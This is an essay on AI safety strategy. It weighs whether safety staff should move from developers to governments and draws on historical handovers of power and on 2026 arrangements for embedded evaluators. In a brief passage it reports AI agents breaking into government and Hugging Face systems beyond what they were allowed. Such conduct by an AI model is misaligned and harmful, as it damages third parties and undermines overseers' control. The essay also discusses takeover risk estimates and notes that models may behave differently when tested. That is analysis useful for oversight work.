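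After a series of departures from OpenAI, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil urged laboratory staff to consider working in government. He thought they could do little to improve how a laboratory governed itself, because their colleagues had already thought hard about AGI and competition dominated the decisions. He expected governments to be more likely than laboratories to act on their work, because governments were still unsure what to do and people who understood the technology could explain specific threats to national-security officials.

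The main objection to moving safety work out of the laboratories was that the people most serious about safety would leave first, until almost nobody there shared their concern. Wasil agreed that this would be a problem if very many left, but he thought that higher pay, less bureaucracy and better-informed colleagues would keep more of them there than was ideal. He also suspected that the departures had strengthened the case for staying at OpenAI, relative to staying at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

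The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, shifted its focus as an organisation from technical research on making AI safe to communications and policy. The rule may well favour such a change, because technical research can take many years and reduces risk only if developers use it. But the rule also applies to policy work. The international halt that the institute wants would have a very large effect, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

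*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes a broader case for political work. Its author runs a think tank that does such work and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author thinks people already know enough to reduce the risk substantially, and cites SaferAI's ratings of developers' risk management as evidence. The best developer scored 35%, while a company that copied all its competitors' good practices would score 59%. The author attributes this gap to a lack of enforcement, which in turn is attributed to policymakers not believing in the danger. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

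The same essay cites an estimate from Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The essay's author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. The author also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue and found the word "takeover" in just one. That search was too narrow, as a reader who checked the submissions with an AI model found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. The author accepted the correction but maintained that fewer than 1% described a threat to humanity's existence.

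These figures support the claim that advocacy is short of people. They are much weaker evidence that safety staff should leave developers, because the essay compares two kinds of work, not two actors. It even recommends advocacy aimed at laboratory employees, who can press their chief executives to speak more candidly to heads of state, which makes developers one of the routes by which a warning reaches a government.

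*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) found similar priorities among attendees of a February summit on existential risk. Asked to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

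The question was about where to add resources, so respondents could rank an essential field low if they thought it had enough people. The popularity of corporate advocacy, which aims to influence companies, suggests that many respondents had not given up on influencing developers. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

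### Arguments for staying

A few employees may be able to do a lot at a developer that is not especially careful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has sketched four plans for different amounts of political will. In Plan D, which resembles the present, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place. In Plan C, a leading developer is willing to spend its lead on safety. In Plan B, the US government helps to gain time. Plan A involves a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown.

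*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports Greenblatt's tentative estimates that the probability of AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. Even with that change, the estimated reduction is about 26 percentage points, which is very large, and the essay treats it as a reason for political work.

But a campaign achieves this reduction only if it succeeds, so the rule multiplies the reduction by the chance of success. If a campaign makes a switch from Plan D to Plan A one percentage point more likely, it lowers the risk by 0.26 points. If Plan D continues and its insiders reduce the risk from 45% to 44%, they achieve nearly four times as much. Nobody knows which one-point change is easier to achieve. The comparison also leaves out Plans B and C, which a campaign might bring about more easily than Plan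 A.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, described the situation in Plan D in *Ten people on the inside*. When only ten people are doing this work, gaining or losing one makes a noticeable difference. Shlegeris has said that developers could remove much of the problem by doing about 40 things, "none of which seem that hard". That is a reason to stay, because someone inside has to install these safeguards. But he has also become much less hopeful about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to install, which is a reason to want a law requiring them.

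Safety researchers who leave a developer may also lose access to its unreleased models. If developers use their best models internally for longer before releasing them, outsiders will know less about the most dangerous ones. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests that outsiders could not have run without its permission. But much safety research doesn't need the newest model, and open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a researcher who leaves can still study fairly advanced systems. The case for staying is therefore much stronger for someone who tests unreleased models or can delay a release than for someone whose research would be just as useful outside.

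### Working with a government that isn't interested

A person who moves to government may arrive when nobody there is interested in safety. Political interest can fall quickly, as it did between the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Jess Whittlestone recommends three responses: trying to raise interest, finding measures that also serve a government's other goals, and preparing proposals for the next time interest rises. She would like the field to do all three at once.

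Each response improves a different part of the calculation. Raising interest increases the chance that a government acts. A measure that serves other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power grids, may have a smaller effect on AI risk but a much better chance of adoption. Preparation shortens the delay. In the invented example, moving the work to the government becomes better than leaving it where it is if preparation has cut the government's delay from 18 months to less than eight months.

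In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht explains why getting politicians interested in AI safety has become harder. Early advocates succeeded with leaders such as Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, partly because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. By 2025, many politicians thought they understood it and wanted to know which side an expert was on. Voters supported safety rules in polls but cared more about other issues. Neither American party had adopted AI safety as its cause, and the proposals were too costly to pass quietly with bipartisan support.

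Leicht also warned against easy victories. If advocates support a badly designed state law, opponents can blame them for its failures when a more important bill comes up. A small effect now may therefore reduce the chance of a large one later, and advocates can easily miss this when they judge each piece of work separately.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, and they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. A forced choice doesn't show how much voters care, but the November exit poll suggests that AI and data centres together now influence many votes. The president can still veto a popular bill.

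Officials may also worry about AI and still not act. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national-security practitioners, 61% of whom thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. One respondent still expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which may have changed some minds. In a separate Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, one of the main fears was that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Someone who leaves a laboratory to work for such a government might find that it follows the laboratory's advice.

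One campaigner can still sometimes get a government's attention. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, got members of parliament from several parties to back a public statement and prompted hearings on superintelligence. This is encouraging evidence that politicians may listen, but much weaker evidence that persuading them would have much effect, since Canada has little direct control over the leading American and Chinese developers.

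### Timing work when the deadline is unknown

People in the field were debating when to do their work long before these windows seemed short. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord began by arguing that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. He called this nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to safe AI may later find that it was wrong, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

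Some work is worth more when people do it early. Correcting a movement's direction early prevents years of wasted effort, and people who gain skills or organise better sooner benefit for longer. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that must happen in order, although he was least sure how much this mattered for research.

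His advice was to spend the next decade mainly on building the movement and choosing its direction, and to leave most specific research until later. He was relying on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If a developer's window will close in 18 months, new recruits have little time to contribute, and the danger is close enough that it is easier to judge which research will help. He is still right that flexible resources, such as political influence, money and general skills, remain useful when plans change. A safety researcher who is unsure whether to move should therefore favour work that would be useful to both a developer and a government.

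In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave more weight to early dangers because only people working now can help with them, while many others will have time to work on distant ones. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling adds about the same amount to that chance. One extra researcher is then worth half as much on a problem that will receive twice as much work in total.

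Cotton-Barratt compared the value of safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with that of work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He multiplied three ratios: how likely the early case is compared with the later one, how relevant present work is to each, and how many more resources the later problem will receive. A few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the later case, even though they judged the early case much less likely.

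In another version of the model, where work done now attracts more work later, the later case came out about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates also varied enough that replacing one person's figures with another's could reverse the answer. Those for the ratio of resources, for example, ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value and favoured a portfolio of both.

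The same reasoning applies to actors whose windows differ in length. Only people available now can help a developer whose window lasts one year, while many more will have time to help a government whose window lasts ten. A short window is not in itself a reason to stop helping an actor, as long as the work can be ready in time. But if that actor already has most of the field's staff, diminishing returns are a reason against sending more.

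Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026) with a much wider range of dates. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years from now. He estimates about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to take effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the risk of being too late.

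Under the rule, keeping 80% after five years implies an average window of about 22 years. With the four-year window in the invented example, the same project would keep only 29%. Much of the disagreement about slow projects is therefore about the average window, w. Ord's discount may also be too small for this decision, because an actor can lose its leverage before AI transforms the world.

Despite the 80% figure, he still sees a case for urgent work. He argues that safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today and can outweigh the risk of being late. When he spoke to Robert Wiblin in August 2026, he agreed that preparing for early arrival was more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

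### When to divide the effort

The rule shows where one person would do more good when both actors have equal help. If everyone followed it without looking at what others were doing, they would all go to the same actor, which would be a mistake because extra work has diminishing returns. If those returns diminish in the way Cotton-Barratt assumed, effort is best divided in proportion to the two values. In the invented example, the values are 0.254 for the developer and 0.206 for the government, so 55% of the work would go to the developer and 45% to the government.

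Suppose 80 out of 100 people work with the developer and the other 20 with the government. The next person would achieve about 3.2 times as much with the government, even though the rule favours the developer when the numbers are equal. People should keep moving until about 45 are with the government, or somewhat fewer after accounting for what is lost by moving. If handover work is a separate option and h is 1.28, handover work and direct work with the developer should each get a little over a third of the total effort, and government work should get the rest.

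A single funder who controlled all the money could aim for such a division directly. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models this kind of funder, who decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Real funders each control only part of the money, and they react to one another. If a large foundation starts paying for government work, smaller donors may stop funding it. Each donor therefore has to consider what the others will probably fund and what will be left unfunded.

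Moving everyone makes sense when safety staff can achieve almost nothing by staying with one actor. In the example, even if the developer's average window shrinks to five weeks, about 10% of the effort should stay. But that calculation assumes small teams are useful. If 10% of the effort is two people and the work needs five, the two would probably achieve more by joining the others. Moving everyone is also reasonable if a developer has stopped listening to its safety staff and won't let them share anything with officials, since they can do neither direct work nor handover work.

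In most other cases, it is better to move some safety staff and keep others at the developer. Newcomers and staff whose research doesn't depend on a developer's unreleased models should move first. Staff who test such models, or who are about to give officials useful tools, should usually move last.

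## What makes a handover of power last

When a developer's safety staff go to work for a government, they bring their knowledge, but the next government can close their team. A handover achieves little unless the receiver can still use its new capacity after the giver has lost its leverage. The giver must also be willing to part with something valuable that it could still keep. Political scientists have several explanations for why powerful people sometimes do this, and five handovers since 1945 show what can happen afterwards.

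### Why a leading state ties its own hands

A country that wins a major war suddenly has far more power than its neighbours. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) writes that it can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they will join such an order only if the leader accepts limits on itself, which Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint". The leader gives up some freedom now in return for favourable rules, which may outlast its lead because the other members come to rely on them.

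The United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO between 1944 and 1951. It tried to bind other countries while leaving itself as free as possible, but these institutions still limited what it could do.

Ikenberry thinks this bargain works best when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. A large gap means the leading state has more to offer and gives weaker states more reason to fear it. Democracies can make more believable promises, partly because outsiders can watch their debates and try to influence them. In 1815 Britain proposed a general security guarantee, but the proposal failed mainly because the autocratic states involved could not bind themselves. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the tsar's personal and rather eccentric views.

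Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO bind states as Ikenberry claims. His doubt is reasonable, because a state strong enough to create an institution is often strong enough to ignore it. In Ikenberry's favour, the main Western institutions survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, the enemy that had helped unite them. But Ikenberry wrote only about a decade after that collapse, and the United States has since left several international organisations.

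Giving up power can also bring a quicker reward. In the 17th century, English kings needed loans for their wars, but lenders could not force a sovereign to repay. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that once Parliament and independent courts had taken over some of the king's powers, his promises to repay became believable and he could borrow. Moe points out in *Power and Political Institutions* that the kings did not see this benefit beforehand and fiercely resisted the change, which came only through violence and revolution. An actor may therefore refuse a handover that would benefit it.

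### Protecting a policy from the next government

Elected politicians face a similar problem at home, because their opponents will eventually take over any agency they create. Moe's earlier work describes how they try to protect it by writing detailed rules into law, hiring professionals who will defend their independence, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. This protection, called insulation, makes the agency harder to sabotage, but also slower and less able to adapt.

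Insulation works well in the United States because opponents can block a bill at many veto points. Moe notes that supporters may need a strong coalition to create an agency, but a weaker one can protect it by blocking any new law.

De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, asked which groups would accept the drawbacks of insulating their programmes. In his model, two groups compete for office repeatedly. In a simplified version, one group holds office in a share p of all years, and every year counts equally. Its programme is worth 1 in a year when no other programme is running, and β < 1 when the rival's programme is also running. If the group leaves its programme unprotected, the rival scraps it on taking office, so it is worth an average of p per year.

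Insulation keeps the programme running permanently but multiplies its value by α, another number below 1, because the protective rules make it less effective. If the rival does not insulate its own programme, the average value is α[p + (1 − p)β]. The group should therefore insulate if

α > p / [p + (1 − p)β]

If β is 0.8, a group that holds office 20% of the time should insulate its programme if the programme would keep at least 24% of its effectiveness, while a group that holds office 80% of the time should do so only if it would keep at least 83%. The model predicts that electorally weak groups will insulate most. De Figueiredo adds that weak groups' programmes will therefore work less well than those of stronger groups, which may seem to justify the weak groups' lack of electoral success.

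In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government with a majority can repeal its predecessor's protections along with everything else. A programme then survives only if each side leaves the other's alone, expecting the same treatment when it loses office. With the same payoffs, both sides will do this if

β ≥ 1 − δ + δm

m is the stronger side's chance of winning each election, and δ is the weight both sides give the next term relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, β has to be at least 0.55 when both sides are equally likely to win, but 0.82 when one side wins 80% of the time. The published version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002), accordingly predicts that in systems with few veto points, cooperation is greatest when political uncertainty is greatest.

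Ikenberry's dominant state and de Figueiredo's weak group both have more power now than they can count on later, which makes a handover attractive to them. A developer that expects to stay ahead has little reason to give a regulator power, and one that rivals have already overtaken has less to offer. The best time to ask a developer for a handover is when it still has its lead but has started to believe the forecasts of its own decline.

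### Courts as insurance

A party that writes a constitution may soon be in opposition under it. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that such a party creates a strong court as a form of insurance, so that it can challenge the next government's actions. It should do so if

probability of losing × expected cost of losing > cost of having the court

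The harm a court does to the party includes rulings against it when it wins power. Suppose losing without a court would do the party 10 units of harm. If it has a 60% chance of losing, it should accept a court that does it up to 6 units of harm, but if the chance is 20%, the limit is 2 units.

A rival theory is that parties create courts to make their own promises believable, which implies that a dominant party should want a stronger court because others have more reason to fear it. Ginsburg's insurance theory predicts that a dominant party will want a weaker court, because it expects to govern and doesn't want to be constrained. He compared 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found that strong, independent courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics. This supports his theory, although the sample is small.

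Fear of losing can also have the opposite effect. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in regimes that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies, political competition makes courts less independent, because weak rulers need obedient judges more than strong rulers do. A developer that is falling behind might similarly fight regulation instead of preparing a regulator.

The next government may also disable an institution set up as insurance. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, describes how Hungary's politicians changed the membership and jurisdiction of the Constitutional Court after it had repeatedly ruled against the government. From 2015, Poland's government changed how judges were appointed and refused to publish some court decisions. The courts in both countries continued to exist but could no longer do the job their founders had intended.

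### Atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

Five prominent examples can show how handovers last or fail, but not how often they succeed, because the examples are not a random sample. The American atomic programme provides an example of a handover that lasted and one that failed.

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army ran the atomic bomb programme. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb did not want the armed forces to control it in peacetime. They could not decide the matter, but they had technical knowledge that Congress lacked, and they lobbied against a bill of October 1945 that would have given the military a large role. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the Army's laboratories, factories and nuclear material, along with more than 40,000 workers, most of them employed by contractors.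 It kept control until Congress divided its duties between two new agencies in the 1970s.

The attempt to hand control of nuclear technology to an international body failed. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by American officials and their advisers, proposed a world authority that would run the most dangerous nuclear work itself. The report, as quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, said this authority should be "in the very forefront of technical competence", because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

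Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, his one major change was to insist on "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. Kihss, in *1946*, reported on 30 December that the UN's atomic commission had adopted these principles by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

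The terms were also lopsided. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes a deal in which other countries would have accepted intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it tested a bomb in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had still thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The UN disbanded its commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the plan had proposed.

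Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Nevertheless, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

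AI is harder to hand over than nuclear technology was in 1946, when one government owned all of it and its rival needed rare materials and several years to catch up. Today several private companies own the leading models, and open models are only a few months behind. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* also notes that everyone had seen the bomb destroy cities, whereas a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it.

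### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

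The scientists had relied on persuasion, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the research. In June 1976 it issued guidelines based on those precautions and made them a condition of its funding. This turned a voluntary pause among colleagues into rules an outside body could enforce. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many followed them voluntarily. Congress considered bills to cover private research but passed none. This gap would be much more serious in AI, because frontier developers get their money from investors and customers and do not depend on public grants. Berg's colleagues also had less reason to race than AI developers do, because the field still had little commercial money in 1974.

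### Communications satellites, 1964 to 1979

The United States dominated satellite communications in the early 1960s, but a worldwide telephone service needed ground stations and customers in other countries. In August 1964, the United States and its partners signed agreements to create INTELSAT, which would own a shared satellite system. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created, managed the system and started with 61% of the ownership and votes. The Europeans wanted more influence, so the agreements were interim and set a timetable for negotiating permanent ones.

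INTELSAT's permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped each member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40%, and by 1979 an international staff had replaced Comsat as manager. INTELSAT remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001, when its members turned it into a private company.

This is close to Ikenberry's bargain on a small scale. The United States gave up its majority and obtained a global system that other countries helped pay for. The scheduled renegotiation also meant that the weaker members did not have to reopen the terms against American resistance. But INTELSAT offered a service that all its members wanted to buy, whereas members of an AI agreement would mostly have to refrain from something profitable. The agreement would also have to bind several competing companies instead of one with an official role.

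### Listening for nuclear tests, 1976 to 1996

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear explosions. Although no treaty banning all nuclear tests was close, the group designed a way to exchange data and ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991. It started a third in 1995, while governments were negotiating a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and its monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work.

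The network now has around 300 stations and has detected all of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The treaty has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. The organisation can therefore collect and share data but cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site.

Seismologists had solved much of the technical problem of detecting nuclear tests before politicians were ready to negotiate. They had 20 years to do it, and the shock waves they measured cross borders whether or not governments cooperate. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, so verifying an AI agreement will probably depend much more on access to private data centres. The people designing the verification may also have far less time.

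### The internet's naming system, 2014 to 2016

The internet needs a single master list of endings such as .com and .uk, so that an address leads to the same place everywhere. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, maintained this list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved changes to the list. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, but refused to hand it to a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

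Other governments had long objected to American control of the internet's domain name system, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 made that control harder to defend. Because Washington acted before it had to, it could set conditions on who took over. Engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups spent two years agreeing on a plan. Some members of Congress tried to stop the handover and four states sued, but a judge refused to block it, and the US government's contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the system, expired on 1 October 2016.

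ICANN already did the work and earned its income from fees on domain names, so the change of control caused no disruption. To replace American supervision, the plan gave the internet community the power to reject ICANN's budgets and remove its directors. It also strengthened the independent review of ICANN's decisions.

The handover took two and a half years, even though the department had mostly approved routine changes and nobody could gain a military or commercial lead by maintaining the list faster. Giving up control of powerful AI models would involve much higher stakes.

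### Five tests

These cases and theories suggest five tests of whether a handover will last.

A handover of power lasts only if the receiver can use its new capacity without the giver's consent. INTELSAT's other members gained that ability only when the United States lost its majority. One way to test a handover is to ask what would happen if the giver refused to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute faced such a refusal when the US government blocked its early access to American models.

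A handover of power lasts only if the capacity is hard to take back. A law can protect it if many actors could block its repeal, and so can members who have invested their own money. But a rule that is hard to cancel is also hard to correct, so a regulator's existence and powers need more protection than its technical rules do. The NIH could relax its guidelines without waiting for Congress, whereas a compute threshold fixed in law might stay in force after it stops being useful.

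The body receiving power needs staff, money and legal authority, and the handover can fail if it lacks any one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission received all three. The test-ban organisation has expert staff and a budget, but no legal authority to inspect. The NIH had no authority over private companies.

The receiver must be ready to use the power before the giver loses it. The civilian commission took control 15 months after the first atomic energy bill, and the NIH guidelines came 23 months after Berg's letter. The internet handover took two and a half years, INTELSAT's permanent agreements took eight and a half, and the seismologists' preparations took 20. Even the quickest of these took almost four times as long as the four-month lag of open AI models, so a developer that hopes to hand over a dangerous discovery in time will need a receiver that already exists.

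Finally, someone other than the giver must be able to constrain the receiver. The table applies all five tests to the cases, with separate rows for the two atomic handovers.

| Receiver | Acts without the giver's consent | Costly to take back | Staff, money and authority | Ready in time | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| World atomic authority | Never created | Never created | Never created | No | Never created |
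| NIH, for gene splicing | Yes | Yes | Not over companies | Yes | Yes |
| INTELSAT after 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test-ban monitoring | Mostly, though states host the stations | Partly | No right to inspect yet | Yes | Yes |
| ICANN after 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are judgements, and the tests are based partly on the successful cases, so those cases' high scores do not prove that the tests work. A fairer trial would apply the tests to handovers whose results are still unknown.

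### The fear of concentrated power

Many people who worry about AI worry at least as much about what a government would do with it. An agency that could stop any developer might use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic of the president. If it also held the most capable models, a small group of officials could use them for surveillance or to keep themselves in office. Moe's account of agencies gives more reason for this fear. The losers in politics must obey the agency the winners create unless they leave the country, whereas a business partner can walk away from a bad deal. Insulating the agency from politics would then also protect it from voters who wanted to reform it.

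The requirement that someone can constrain the receiver is meant to meet this objection. It is compatible with the requirement that the receiver can act without the giver's consent, as long as the check comes from someone other than the giver. When the Commerce Department lost its say over the internet's master list, the internet community gained the power to remove ICANN's directors. An AI agency could likewise be independent of the companies it regulates and still answer to courts and a legislature.

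The checks on the Atomic Energy Commission were too weak. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated nuclear safety, and it could keep much of its work secret. Critics argued for years that it put promotion ahead of safety, and Congress eventually gave the two jobs to different agencies. An AI agency that both buys advanced models for the armed forces and decides whether they are safe would have a similar conflict of interest.

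Limiting the recipient's power can also help a handover last. Ikenberry writes that a constitutional order will "limit the returns to power", so that losing once does not mean losing everything. If an agency has unlimited powers, every opponent has a reason to destroy it or, worse, to capture it. Opponents have less reason to abolish an agency if they can appeal against its decisions and do not expect it to ruin them.

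No design fully answers the objection that the recipient could be captured. Courts in Hungary and Poland were supposed to restrain their governments, but the governments brought them under control. Before handing over a capacity, a developer should therefore consider what the worst government likely to inherit it could do with it. Testing tools and incident reports would be of limited use to such a government, but the weights of a powerful model could be extremely dangerous in its hands. The power to order a model stopped falls between these, and is safer if each order expires after a few weeks and the developer can challenge it in court. If the checks on a recipient are weak, the developer should hand over information and tools but keep the weights.

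## What developers can pass to governments

A developer can give a government knowledge of its models, access to them, and its cooperation with a lawful order to stop. It can also provide the staff, tools and computing that officials need to use these. Developers offered some of this in 2026, but most of what they handed over went to private evaluators, and the companies or the White House can withdraw much of the rest.

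### Knowledge of models and incidents

Governments mostly know only what developers choose to tell them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this in his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his remark about the company's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If officials had a right to a developer's test results, they could begin repairing software vulnerable to a new model before anyone outside the company has that model.

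Incident reports would let a government limit the damage from a failure. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A duty to report within three days would have given Australia at least a week more to look for further damage. It would not have helped the American agencies, because OpenAI had not noticed those intrusions. To find incidents that a company has missed, officials need access to its logs and investigators who can read them.

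Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its models internally, though that use would give the earliest warning of automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and progress on messier tasks may have been slower.

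Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the findings were commercially sensitive and might help others accelerate too. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but a weak one to keep them from a government that can guard secrets. With the full figures, officials could decide in advance what rate of acceleration should trigger emergency measures, and would know when a company reached it.

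### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's essay called for three steps. The first was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The second was coordination on safety and pace among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised the evaluators a desk, a badge, a company laptop, direct contact with staff, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

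Outsiders had mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well a company monitors its own use of a model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

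Six METR employees now work at Anthropic on terms close to those Amodei described. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have much the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic excluded the architecture because METR's staff may also work with competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details where they really matter.

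Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

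On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors with narrower terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as the company intends. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

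Apollo can publish its methods and conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The assessors must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

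These limits matter because Amodei had proposed that evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments does that. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's inquiry into Hugging Face, apparently over sharing information with outside collaborators. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but they also know what the company keeps from outsiders.

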